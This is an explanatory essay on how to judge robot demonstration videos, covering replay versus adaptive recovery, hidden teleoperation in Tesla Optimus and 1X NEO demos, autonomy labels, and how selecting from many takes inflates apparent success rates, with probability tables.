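How far someone moves the object also matters. Pat Marion, who led perception software for Atlas, explained how the robot handled moved boxes during parkour in *How Boston Dynamics makes Atlas run, flip & vault* (Marion, 2021). Engineers gave Atlas a rough map of the course, and it filled in the details with a depth camera that measured its surroundings 15 times a second. If someone moved a box half a metre to the side, Atlas would find it and jump there, but if someone moved it too far, the software would not find it and the robot would stop. A video of the half-metre shift would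 show Atlas recovering, but not that a larger shift would have made it stop.

### Retry rules and learned policies

Engineers can write the choosing step by hand, as a list of actions with a check after each one. For a box on the floor, it might look like this:

1. Look for the box. If it isn't in view, turn and look again.
2. Walk towards the box until it is within reach.
3. Look again. If the box is out of reach, go back to step 1.
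4. Grasp the box and lift it.
5. Check that the hands are holding something. If they aren't, go back to step 1.

This list would produce everything Atlas does with the box while the man teases it in the 2016 video. The check in step 5 fails when he knocks the box away, and the check in step 3 fails when he slides it out of reach. Boston Dynamics may have used something quite different, and most of the difficulty is in making a two-legged machine carry out each step. But the persistence that struck viewers needs only an instruction to go back to the beginning. One commenter on HN Theater found it poignant that the robot would keep trying forever without getting angry. Another replied that a web server also answers every request but, because it doesn't have a human shape, nobody calls it "him".

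A learned policy doesn't need a list of this kind. Boston Dynamics describes the one behind the 2025 Atlas as a neural network with 450 million parameters. It takes in camera images, measurements of the robot's posture and a written instruction, and it outputs target positions for the hands, feet, torso and neck, along with the grippers' joint positions. When a part falls, the images change, and the network produces the movements that its training has linked to images like those. It learned these recoveries from people's demonstrations. Toyota Research Institute (2025), which developed the policy with Boston Dynamics, says the main advantage is that engineers no longer have to do the laborious work of programming each ability by hand.

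The two approaches can also be combined. The 2025 Atlas video shows one policy carrying out a long job in three parts, each started by a new written instruction. The policy controls how the robot moves within each part, but something outside it determines when the next part starts. Boston Dynamics does not say whether a person or a program sends the instructions.

A retry rule and a learned policy can look the same on camera, since in both cases the robot reaches, misses, perhaps hesitates, and reaches again. A robot that returns to exactly the same pose before every attempt may be following a programmed sequence, and one that corrects its reach partway through may be using a learned policy. But these are weak clues, because engineers can also program mid-reach corrections, and a network can learn to return to a starting pose if the people demonstrating the task did.

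Causing a failure that the designers hadn't prepared for would be more revealing. The man could tip the box onto a face that has no tag, or wedge it under the shelf. A written sequence with no suitable rule would stop or repeat an action that can't work. A learned policy might produce a sensible response, but it might also repeat the same useless reach if its training contained nothing similar.

Crowe quotes a test of generality for SpotMini's door opening proposed by Rodney Brooks, who founded the robot companies iRobot and Rethink Robotics. Brooks said he would be impressed when someone from outside Boston Dynamics could take the robots by truck to a place of their own choosing, switch them on and command them to go through a door. In 2018 he suspected that this was many years away. Crowe also noticed that robots in the recent videos never opened doors with round knobs. A robot that can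 get through a door while a man with a hockey stick interferes could therefore still fail to open one with a round knob.

### What a recovery rules out

Recovering a moved box is evidence against open-loop replay for the same reason that staggering after a shove is. If someone moves the box at a time and to a place not fixed in advance, a recorded motion could reach it only by luck.

The luck can be estimated. Suppose the man could leave the box anywhere in an area of floor measuring 1 m by 0.5 m, and the robot can grasp the box only if its hands arrive within 5 cm of the right place in each direction. A recording that always reaches for the same spot in that area, away from its edges, would succeed with a probability of:

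(0.1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.5) = 0.02, or 2 per cent

If the robot has to reach the right place after each of two unrelated moves, the probability falls to 0.04 per cent, so sliding the box away repeatedly provides better evidence than moving it once.

The same calculation shows when a recovery proves nothing. If the man nudges the box 3 cm and the hands can tolerate an error of 5 cm, a robot replaying a recorded motion will succeed every time. Its hands go where they would have gone anyway, though it appears to have adapted. Wide grippers and soft fingers make this more likely. To judge a recovery, viewers need to compare how far the object moved with the error the grasp can absorb, and they usually know neither figure precisely.

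A rehearsed disturbance is harder to rule out. Engineers could record a robot's movements as it reaches for a box at one mark on the floor, stops, steps to the left and picks up a box at another mark. They could then replay the movements while a colleague, after practising, slides the box from the first mark to the second at the right moment. The video would look like a recovery, even though the person was adapting to the robot. There is no evidence that Boston Dynamics did this, and its account of the SpotMini test excludes it for that video. But a video is evidence of recovery only if the timing of the disturbance was unplanned, and a viewer can't see whether it was.

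Some disturbances are harder to rehearse than others. A box knocked out of a robot's hands bounces and turns, so it will rarely land within a few centimetres of a chosen spot. Sliding a box with a stick gives the person more control. A door is the easiest to rehearse with, because its hinges return the handle to the same place every time it shuts. When the man dragged SpotMini backwards, the handle's position relative to the robot did change unpredictably, but a person may have stepped in after that disturbance.

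A robot can also succeed by continuing what it was already doing. If a person holds a door shut for three seconds and then lets go, a robot that never stops pulling will open it without detecting the interference. The company said SpotMini had cameras to check the door, so it probably did more than keep pulling. A viewer could confirm this from the film only by seeing the robot change its behaviour while the man was pushing, such as shifting its grip or bracing its legs.

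Even a real recovery from an unplanned change leaves several explanations standing.

| What might be controlling the robot | Could it recover from an unplanned move? | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A recording | Only by luck, or if the object hardly moved | Moving the object somewhere else on the next attempt |
| A person watching the robot | Yes | Evidence about who was in control |
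| A written sequence with a retry rule | Yes, if the failure is one that the rule covers | A failure that no rule covers |
| A learned policy | Yes, if its training prepared it for the change | A failure unlike those in its training |

A recovery is strong evidence against the first row, but it hardly helps a viewer choose among the other three. If a skilled operator and a good program would each recover nine times out of ten, seeing one recovery doesn't change the relative odds of the two.

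Even if a robot isn't replaying a recording of the whole sequence, it might still be using shorter stretches of fixed motion. It might look for the box, carry out a prepared reach without using its cameras, and then look again. Atlas's parkour software, for example, chose movements from a library that engineers had prepared, though the controller adjusted them for differences in the course and for slipping feet. The longer a robot moves between looks, the more slowly it can respond when someone moves an object.

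### How far a target moves between looks

Many learned policies predict an action chunk, a short run of future movements, and carry out part of it before using new camera images. According to Boston Dynamics, the policy on its 2025 Atlas predicts 48 actions at a time, which cover 1.6 seconds at 30 actions a second. The robot usually carries out the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds. The policy then runs again on newer images and replaces the rest of the plan.

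If someone moves a part just after the policy has received its images, the robot may keep reaching for the old position for 0.8 seconds. A part moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.4 m in that time, easily enough for the hand to miss it. If the part starts moving at a random moment, the average wait for the next images is half as long, and the part travels 0.2 m on average. The network's time to compute a new chunk and the arm's time to change direction add to this delay.

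A separate control system beneath the policy keeps the robot balanced without needing a new camera image. A shoved robot can therefore step quickly to stay upright even while its hand is still reaching for where a part used to be.

Because of the delay, it also matters whether the object is still moving when the robot reaches for it. If the man slides a part half a metre and leaves it there, the policy's next image will show the new position, and the robot has lost less than a second. If he keeps it moving at 0.5 m/s, each new chunk of actions is based on a position that is soon out of date. The network receives a short history of images and could in principle learn to aim ahead of a moving part, but a recovery that begins after the part has stopped doesn't test this. In the 2016 video, too, Atlas got its box only after the man had stopped moving it.

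A robot can look more often by carrying out fewer actions from each chunk. But a large network then has to run more often, and successive plans may conflict, which can make the robot hesitate between two ways of grasping. Playing the actions faster also shortens the time between looks. Boston Dynamics found that it could generally run its policies 1.5 to 2 times as fast without much effect on performance. At double speed, the 24 actions take 0.4 seconds, so a part moving at 0.5 m/s travels at most 0.2 m between looks.

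In a video with 30 frames a second, viewers can measure the robot's reaction time to within a few hundredths of a second by counting the frames between when the stick touches the box and when the robot's hand changes course. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second or more to react to something unexpected, and an operator watching through a video link takes longer. If a robot repeatedly changed course within a tenth of a second of an unplanned movement, a human operator could hardly be responsible. A delay of half a second would fit an operator and the 2025 Atlas policy equally well.

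## Whether the robot or a hidden operator responded

A robot that picks up a box after someone has moved it is almost certainly not replaying recorded movements, but a person watching through its cameras could have guided its hands to the new place. Viewers have believed that at least two robots, Stanford University's PR1 and Tesla's Optimus, were moving on their own when an operator was controlling them. Many makers now say that no one was controlling their robot, but viewers can rarely verify this from the footage.

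### Five degrees of human control

Human control of a robot can range from moving every finger to doing nothing, with several arrangements in between. Suppose a robot is reaching for a box when someone slides the box half a metre to the left.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens when the box moves | Whose adaptability the clip displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Moves the robot's arms and hands, often with a VR headset and hand controllers | The person sees the box move and reaches after it | The person's |
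| Choosing among automatic skills | Picks actions such as "step left" or "grasp" | The grasp corrects itself or misses, and the person picks the next action | The program's within an action, the person's between actions |
| "Go" commands | Starts the task, then leaves the robot alone | The program looks for the box and tries again | The program's, until the next command |
| Remote rescue | Takes over if the robot gets stuck | The program tries first, and the person steps in if it fails | The program's for easy disturbances, the person's for hard ones |
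| Full autonomy | Nothing during the task | The program deals with it | The program's |

The three middle rows cause most of the confusion, because a maker can honestly call the robot autonomous in each of them if "autonomous" describes only the time between one human input and the next. A command sent before the interference has little bearing on the recovery, but one sent afterwards may be the most important part of it, as the second "go" in SpotMini's door video may have been.

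Remote rescue can make a robot look much more robust than it is. Suppose people interfere with a robot 100 times and its program recovers from 60 of the disturbances. An operator takes over in the other 40 cases and saves 36 of them. The robot appears to recover 96 times out of 100, but the operator is responsible for more than a third of those recoveries. The operator also handles the most difficult disturbances, and those recoveries are likely to make the best videos.

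The table describes control of the hands. A robot can balance automatically while following an operator's commands, as BigDog did, so a shove to the chest and a knock to the box may test two different controllers in the same clip.

### Stanford's PR1 and Tesla's Optimus

A well-known video shows Stanford's PR1, the forerunner of Willow Garage's PR2 research robot, tidying a room. In 2012 the robotics website Hizook pointed out that a person had teleoperated the robot throughout, without viewers knowing, and that the video seemed to run at many times real speed. Travis Deyle, who wrote the article, admired the hardware, but he expected any sane viewer to conclude that robots could already tidy a room by themselves. He thought that was many years away, and he proposed on-screen labels to prevent such mistakes.

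In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of the company's humanoid, Optimus, taking a T-shirt out of a basket and folding it. According to New Atlas' *Busted*, a viewer soon noticed a control glove poking into the frame, and Musk posted a clarification about 20 minutes later. IoT World Today's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Folds Laundry in New Video* quotes him as writing that Optimus "cannot yet do this autonomously" but certainly would in future, and would then no longer need a fixed table and a box with only one shirt in it. So Musk admitted that a person was in control and that the set-up was simplified.

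People outside Tesla first got to interact directly with Optimus on 10 October 2024, when the robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests in Burbank, California. Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video", according to Understanding AI. That would also be true of any teleoperated robot, and Musk did not mention operators on the webcast. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the event. They said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests, while the robots walked without outside control. One of them said that Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand, too late to get the software ready.

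Six days after the event, Milan Kovac, a Tesla engineer working on Optimus, confirmed that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). The next day Tesla posted a video of Optimus walking around one of its buildings and wrote that the robot could explore unfamiliar spaces autonomously. That claim was about walking, which Bloomberg's sources had already described as automatic, so it didn't show how much the robot could do with its hands without human help.

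In an unplanned disturbance at the party, one robot fell over when someone's handbag caught its hand, Kovac said, according to Benzinga. If software controlled the legs and a person controlled the arms, either could have caused the fall. The software may have made the robot step too late, or the operator may have kept pulling without noticing the bag.

In December 2025 an Optimus robot was handing out bottles of water at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". In a five-second video posted on Reddit, it knocks over several bottles, raises both hands to its head and falls backwards. Electrek's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* (2025) argues that the gesture strongly suggests a remote operator pulling off a VR headset, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Optimus Robot Collapses in a Hilariously Suspicious Way* calls this the most likely explanation. But Fortune's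 *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) says that nobody outside Tesla knows what happened. Tesla did not respond to questions from Gizmodo or Fortune.

The fall and the gesture are on film, and Tesla has admitted that it used operators in 2024. These facts make it reasonable to infer, but don't prove, that an operator was controlling the robot in Miami. Tesla has trained its robots using workers in VR headsets, so a neural network could in principle have learned the gesture from a recording that ran on until the worker took the headset off. But it would be quite a coincidence if the network reproduced the gesture just after the robot knocked over the bottles.

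Articles about the fall also quote Musk's words "AI, not tele-operated", which he had written two months earlier about a video of Optimus practising kung fu. In these articles, the quote can look like a denial that the robot was teleoperated when it fell.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that by October 2026 Musk had put off customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027 and had given the robot's AI as one of the reasons.

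### 1X's NEO

The company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, on 28 October 2025. The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern had already tried it. A person with a VR headset was controlling NEO, which nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Token Runner's article and short film about robot videos, quotes the operator as saying in the newspaper's video, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

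1X was fairly open about its use of human operators. Its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), said that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. Owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it didn't yet know. The reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that the company had also labelled two scenes in the video where NEO acted by itself, answering the door and putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied to Brownlee that every action the video portrayed as AI was completely autonomous.

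The company has said less about what an Expert does. The launch statement uses the word "guide", whereas the order page, 1X's *NEO*, says that an Expert can "remotely supervise" the robot's actions. Supervising could mean steering both arms, or just watching and being ready to stop the robot. In August 2026 OODA Loop carried a report that 1X had still not specified which functions would work fully autonomously at launch. If an owner posts a video of a relative knocking a cup out of NEO's hand, online viewers won't know whether an Expert was booked for that hour, although the owner will.

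### Disputes over Figure and others in 2026

Several recent arguments concern Figure, a Californian company whose chief executive, Brett Adcock, regularly denies using teleoperation in its videos. When the company introduced its Figure 03 robot in a film, Adcock said that "nothing in this film is teleoperated", according to The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes*. In March 2026 the company released a video of a robot clearing a table, picking up toys and arranging cushions. Musk asked on X whether the robot was autonomous or remotely controlled, and Adcock replied that it was fully autonomous (Benzinga, 2026).

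In May Figure streamed live video of its humanoids sorting packages on a moving belt, and millions of people watched. Some viewers thought the robots' hand gestures showed that humans were operating them. Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026) quotes Adcock's answer that there was "absolutely no teleoperation". He said that a robot turning left for packages sometimes lifts its left hand out of the way, and that viewers would see this every time it turned. He also said that the software ran entirely on the robots, which had handled close to 60,000 packages in about 50 hours. That is about one package every three seconds, which matches the speed he gave separately.

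Adcock's explanation is easier to test than a bare denial. An operator will scratch an ear or adjust a headset at irregular moments, but a gesture produced by the policy should recur at the same point in the cycle throughout the 50 hours. Anyone with the recording could check the timing. The length of the stream is weaker evidence against an operator, because operators can work in shifts. Bloomberg's report contains no direct evidence of an operator, so the suspicion rests on the gestures alone, and Adcock's explanation of them is plausible.

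A chief executive's statement is still not independent confirmation. Del Rey (2025) found that BMW's account of what Figure's robots were doing at its car plant differed from Adcock's. The disagreement was not about who was controlling the robots, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone other than the maker.

Other cases from 2026 are unresolved. A clip of a person facing a tall humanoid went viral in September, and Ubergizmo's *That Terminator Fight Looks Real, But Autonomy Is The Real Question* (2026) judged the encounter real but found that this didn't prove the robot was fighting autonomously. Unitree's launch post for its H2-X robot in October had 14.7 million impressions and did not mention who or what controlled the robot. Token Runner could not confirm whether the robot in the film was teleoperated. Without evidence either way, the question remains open, and the company's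 silence does not show that an operator was in control.

### "No teleoperation" labels

Labels of this kind are older than the current humanoids. A commenter on Hizook's article who had worked at Willow Garage said that the company required its published videos to disclose teleoperation in every frame. But such labels became common among humanoid makers only after the Optimus shirt video. Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They’re Legit* collected examples from the spring of 2024. The Chinese company Astribot put the words "no teleoperation" in the corner of a video in which its S1 robot irons a shirt and pours wine. The Canadian company Sanctuary AI described its robot as autonomous in a caption. Adcock wrote that a Figure video contained "no teleop" and that the company had filmed it continuously and at normal speed.

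The practice is not universal. On 28 October 2026 Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers. Three, all by Figure, were labelled autonomous, and one by the Chinese company AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five had no label, including three by Boston Dynamics, and Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X. None had a label showing when a person was steering. The sample is small, and a missing label is only weak evidence of an operator, because some companies seldom label anything. A missing label is slightly stronger evidence when the company labels some of its posts, as Unitree did in September with the words "Fully Autonomous".

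An accurate "no teleoperation" label on a video probably means that nobody was moving the robot's arms directly. It may not rule out someone steering the robot across the room, choosing its next skill, sending a second "go" command or putting a dropped object back within reach. It also isn't always clear whether the label covers the whole video or only the scene in which it appears.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* is more specific, describing a four-minute dishwasher task as autonomous, with "no resets and no human intervention". This wording rules out direct control, remote rescue, and someone tidying up between parts of the task. A person could still have given the initial command, but few people would object to that.

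A "no teleoperation" label doesn't rule out open-loop replay. An operator could fold a shirt through the robot on Monday, and the robot could play back the same movements on Tuesday with nobody teleoperating it. Interference can rule out a recording and an accurate label can rule out an operator, so a clip with both is much better evidence of a program that adapts than a clip with only one, provided that the label covers the moment of the interference.

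### Clues in the footage

Viewers spotted the Optimus operator in January 2024 because a hand appeared in the frame. The hand was convincing evidence because its movements seemed to match the robot's, as Gizmodo noted. Otherwise, it could have belonged to someone tidying the table or waiting to stop the robot in an emergency. Not seeing an operator in a video is no evidence of autonomy, since the operators in Burbank were elsewhere and NEO's was in another room.

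A person holding a controller is harder to interpret. In the kung-fu video that Musk described as AI, a man with a video game controller is visible in the background, and Gizmodo could not verify that Optimus was working autonomously. But an ordinary game controller has two thumbsticks and a dozen or so buttons, far too few to direct all the joints of a humanoid through a martial arts routine. 1X lists 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, for NEO's hands alone. The man could have been starting routines, steering the robot's walk or standing by to stop it. Any of these would be compatible with Musk's statement if "tele-operated" means direct control of the limbs, but not if it means any control from a distance.

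Gestures that look human are weak evidence of an operator because many policies learn from human demonstrations. If the demonstrators tended to pause before a difficult grasp or draw back an elbow, the policy may do the same. A gesture is more suspicious if it would be useful only to an operator, like reaching for a headset the robot isn't wearing. It is less suspicious if it recurs in the same circumstances, as Adcock says the gesture by Figure's robot does.

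Speech misled people in both directions at the Burbank party. Mezha (2024) listed the robots' different voices and almost immediate answers, with appropriate gestures, as signs of human operators. TechSpot pointed to a robot whose voice stumbled over the word "autonomous". These were good clues in 2024, but a modern speech system can answer quickly in many voices. A robot's voice and arms can also be controlled separately. A person could talk through a robot that pours drinks by itself, or a chatbot could talk while a person does the pouring. One guest quoted by TechSpot thought it was easy to tell which robots had operators, and seems to have believed the ones at the bar did not. Yet in a video said to be from the same party, an Optimus bartender says a human is assisting it.

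Response delay is the easiest clue to measure, but a reaction that looks too fast for a person is evidence against a hidden operator only if the video runs at its true speed. An operator who takes 0.3 seconds to respond will seem to take 0.1 seconds if the maker triples the speed of the footage. The viewer also has to time the right part of the robot, because a balance program may move the feet immediately after a shove while a person controls the hands.

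### What would settle the matter

The most direct evidence would be a log of every command that reached the robot, with timestamps synchronized to the video. If an operator was controlling the robot directly, the log would contain a continuous stream of arm commands, often dozens a second. If the operator only gave "go" commands, it would contain a few isolated ones, and anyone could check whether one arrived just after the interference. But the maker produces the log and could leave commands out. An outsider could guard against this by recording the robot's network traffic.

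An inspector with access to the policy could test whether it produces the movements that the robot made. The robot would record its camera images and joint positions during the interference, along with any random values the policy used. The inspector would later feed these to the policy and compare its output with the robot's movements. If they match throughout, the policy could have produced the recovery without an operator. A company could allow this test on its own premises without giving away its software.

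An inspector needs access to the robot's communications, and should also choose when and how to interfere so that nobody can prepare a response. Just standing in the room would achieve much less. Reporters and investors stood next to the Optimus robots in Burbank, and one of the investors, Gene Munster, later said he had been "fooled".

The simplest test is to cut the network link. If a robot's radios are off and no cables are attached, a remote operator can't see the box move or send a command, so a robot that still recovers must be relying on software it carries. Figure's package sorters should pass, since Adcock says their software runs entirely on board. A failure would be less informative, because some robots run their policies on a computer across the room and many are designed to halt if they lose contact with the emergency stop. Either kind could stop without the link even if no person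 was controlling it.

The inspector could avoid both problems by leaving the link in place but delaying everything sent between the robot and any human operator by two seconds, except the emergency stop. A teleoperated robot would then start reaching for the moved box at least two seconds late. A robot controlled by a program, whether on board or on a nearby computer, would react as quickly as before.

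These tests are of little use unless the maker has defined "autonomous." A good definition states which human actions count as control, when the autonomous period begins and ends, and how the company scores an attempt in which someone had to step in. Token Runner quotes a scoring rule that Figure published in September 2026 for its tests in unfamiliar homes. If a person had to intervene for safety, the company stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure, so an operator couldn't turn a failure into a success by catching a falling glass. The rule applies to Figure's measured trials, but it may not apply to every video the company posts.

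### Teleoperation for showing hardware and gathering data

Robot makers can reasonably defend teleoperation. Before engineers spend months training a policy to fold a shirt, they need to know whether a new hand can hold one, and the quickest way to find out is to have a person operate it. Operators also supply much of the training. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes people in headsets doing tasks that NEO can't yet do, which also trains its neural network. The 2025 Atlas learned its recoveries from human demonstrations too. A recording in which someone knocks a part away and the operator picks it up again may be the training data a policy needs.

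This is a good defence of teleoperation, and of publishing teleoperated videos as long as the company labels them as such, but it doesn't make the videos evidence of autonomy. After the Burbank event, the Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas called it "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility", Axios reported, and an interference clip with an operator should be read the same way. If the operator recovers a box that someone has knocked away, the clip shows that the robot's arms are quick enough, its hands can grasp the box from an awkward angle, and its cameras show the operator enough to work with. It doesn't show whether a policy could do the same, because the operator noticed the problem and decided what to do about it, and a policy would have to learn those parts of the job.

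A successful recovery under teleoperation shows that the robot's body is capable of it, but a failure doesn't show that the body is incapable, because the operator may be the cause. NEO's slow shirt-folding might be due to its hands, but an operator who can't feel the cloth and sees it through a headset would also be slow. A policy trained on the same robot might eventually do better than the person who taught it, because it can react faster and use joint measurements that the operator doesn't feel.

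## How many attempts lie behind the clip

Even when no operator is secretly helping, a clip doesn't show how many attempts the maker left out. A robot that finds a moved box on film may have failed to find it forty times that afternoon.

One genuine success proves that the robot's motors are strong enough for the task and that some program can control them well enough. This is especially useful to know the first time anyone manages it. But a film of one success is poor evidence of the robot's success rate if the maker picked it from a larger number of attempts. Publishing some attempts and leaving out others is called selection, or cherry-picking, and it can mislead viewers even when every published frame is real.

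### The arithmetic of selection

Call the robot's success rate p and the number of takes n. If every take has the same chance of success and none affects the others, all n takes fail with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one good take is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of failing ten takes in a row, so a maker who films ten takes has an 89% chance of getting a clip of a success. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 90% chance of producing such a clip in a single take. A viewer who thought these two cases equally likely before watching the clip should afterwards put the chance that it shows the better robot at 50.2%. If the viewer knew that each robot had only one take, the odds would be 4.5 to 1 in favour of the better robot.

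The table gives the chance of at least one good take for other combinations.

| Success rate | 1 take | 5 takes | 10 takes | 50 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A team can film fifty two-minute takes in only an hour and forty minutes, and a robot that succeeds one time in twenty would nearly always give them at least one success to publish. Damage limits the number of takes. A robot that misses a box can try again at once, but one that falls after a kick may need a repair, so a clip of a robot picking up a box can have more failures behind it than a clip of a robot being kicked.

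Selection also affects which kicks the public sees, because no two kicks have exactly the same force. Suppose half the kicks in a session are hard and half are light, and the robot recovers from 20% of the hard ones and 90% of the light ones. Light kicks then account for 82% of the recoveries. A maker who publishes a recovery at random will probably show a light kick without meaning to, and viewers can judge its force only roughly.

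### What Boston Dynamics has said about its takes

In October 2018 several people who follow AI complained on Twitter that Boston Dynamics published videos but didn't answer questions about them. James Vincent, then a reporter at The Verge, wrote that he had approached the company several times and "got nothing". Within hours, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics’ inscrutable robots* (2018), Raibert told an audience at a Wired event that the videos show "not the average behavior or the typical behavior" but something more like a target. In June that year, Morning Journal (2018) had quoted a former employee who called the videos an accurate representation of the robots' "best trials" and said that staff shared many "blooper reels" internally. These remarks are consistent with Raibert's statement to Simon that the company wasn't faking anything, but less consistent with his statement that it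 wasn't hiding anything.

Raibert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that a video of Atlas climbing three big steps took 109 tries over about six weeks, and that Boston Dynamics had filmed every one. He was probably talking about the October 2018 parkour video, in which Atlas jumps over a log and leaps up steps, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills*.

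A robot that succeeds 2% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 109 takes. This calculation assumes a constant success rate, but engineers were rewriting the software throughout the six weeks, so the early failures came from versions that were no longer in use by the end. Raibert said that once Atlas had managed the climb it had "a high percentage of success", and that the company was therefore not cheating by showing only its best attempt. That is a fair defence, but to judge the robot's reliability, a viewer would need to know its success rate after the last software change.

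Some of the 109 failures had nothing to do with climbing. Raibert mentions the robot collapsing as soon as someone said go, misjudging the target of a jump, and breaking and spraying oil everywhere. An engineer studying the climb can reasonably exclude a collapse at the start, but for a customer it still counts as a failure because the robot hasn't climbed the steps.

According to CTV News' *Rise of the robots*, Boston Dynamics said in a 2019 video caption that Atlas completed a new gymnastics routine about 80% of the time. The film would have looked the same if the rate had been 20%, but the crew would have needed more attempts on average to record it.

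Boston Dynamics has described a day of filming for a longer parkour video that it released in 2021. That morning, a technician guessed that there was about an even chance of both Atlas robots lasting the day without a repair. The two robots ran the course together. In two of the first four runs, one of them fell at the vault, where Atlas plants an arm on a waist-high beam and jumps over it. On the fifth run, a hydraulic hose burst in one robot's left leg, and the robot staggered a few steps and collapsed. The technician replaced the hose. Engineers studied the logs and adjusted the code after each run, and the robots wobbled through several more runs before the near-perfect one that went into the video.

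Boston Dynamics told The Robot Report that Atlas did the vault correctly about half the time during filming. When it failed, it got over the beam but lost its balance and fell backwards. Ben Stephens, who led the controls team, said in a company video quoted by Digital Trends that "robots crash a lot". Engineers can try moves in simulation first, but the company says this doesn't replace tests on the real robot, particularly for moves like the vault that are close to the limit of what it can do.

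Stephens also told The Robot Report that every move has a small chance of failure and that over almost 90 seconds "those probabilities add up." More exactly, the chances of success multiply. If ten moves each work 95% of the time, the robot will complete all ten 60% of the time. Add a vault that works half the time, and it will complete the routine only 30% of the time. Even then, ten takes would have a 97% chance of producing at least one complete run.

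These figures are all for acrobatics, not for videos in which someone interferes with the robot. Raibert has shown audiences a failed attempt at handling boxes, which is closer to those videos. Digital Trends' *This Boston Dynamics robot is way smarter than its shelf-stacking fail suggests* describes a clip from his TED talk in which Atlas drops a box, stumbles backwards, pulls over a trolley and collapses on the floor. The clip shows that such failures happen, but not how often, because it was chosen for being funny, just as a clip of a success might be chosen for being impressive.

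### Two runs at the same task

Calvert's doctoral dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), contains a fuller record of the attempts behind an interference video. In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) were testing whether Alex, the institute's electric humanoid, could pull open a door and walk through while a person got in the way.

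On 9 March the person disturbed the robot, Alex, three times as it tried to open the door. Alex opened it on the fourth attempt and waited for the person to leave the doorway, but lost its balance on the way through and fell. Four days later the person made Alex lose its grip on the handle four times, mostly by pulling the door back or holding it shut, and then stood in the doorway. Alex opened the door on its fifth attempt, waited again and walked through. The run took 65 seconds.

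A viewer who saw only the video of the run on 13 March would have no reason to suspect the fall. The robot got through the door once in two reported attempts. Two attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate, but one failure in two is reason not to assume that the rate is close to 100%.

Calvert nevertheless calls the 9 March test a success, because it was meant to find out whether the robot would react to interference, and the robot did. By that standard, Alex succeeded both times. The interference may not have caused the fall, since Calvert says the robot often lost its balance while walking through doors around that time. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, but a maker that announces a success rate has to say which one it used.

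### How many successes are enough

Suppose a maker discloses every run of a test, and the robot succeeded in all twenty. A robot with a success rate of p would do this with probability p^20, which is only about 5% if p is 86%. The lower limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 86%. For n successes without a failure, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes without a failure | Success rate is above, at 95% confidence |
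|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 11 | 76% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 32 | 91% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Even if a clip shows the one attempt ever made, it supports only the claim that the robot's success rate is above 5%. Showing that a robot succeeds 99% of the time takes 299 successes in a row, and if one attempt fails, the testers need many more. In a test of twenty attempts, one failure lowers the minimum success rate that the results support from 86% to 78%.

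A percentage is much less informative without the number of attempts. Boston Dynamics gave an 80% success rate for its gymnastics routine. That could mean 8 successes in 10 runs, which would support an underlying rate above 49%, or 80 in 100, which would support one above 72%.

The rows for 11, 12 and 32 successes correspond to tests that Calvert reports. On the night of 14 April 2026, Alex walked up to a door and pushed it open 11 times in a row, then walked up to a door and pulled it open 12 times in a row. The researchers had aimed for at least ten of each, but lost count and kept going. In January, a Unitree H1-2 standing in front of a door had opened it 32 times in about five minutes. (Another passage in the dissertation gives 33, which barely changes the limit.) Each test used one laboratory door, with an operator present.

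The researchers did not disturb the robot during these tests, and it did not walk through the doors because, Calvert explains, it could not yet do so reliably enough to risk the hardware. The perfect scores therefore exclude the part of the task where Alex fell in March. They are good evidence that the robot could reliably open those doors, but the tests did not measure whether it could reliably get past them while someone was interfering.

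The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. With real robots, the chance can change as motors heat up, batteries run down and engineers edit the code. One failure may also have caused another during the parkour filming, where the hose that burst had a dent, possibly from an earlier fall. Repeating a test quickly keeps conditions more constant, but 32 attempts at the same door in five minutes share the same lighting and hinges and almost the same starting position, so the limit of 91% applies only to that door on that day. Calvert offers some evidence that Alex's performance lasted longer than one session. Alex's program for a pull door, unchanged since 12 February, worked on the first try on 17 February and needed only a brief interruption the next day.

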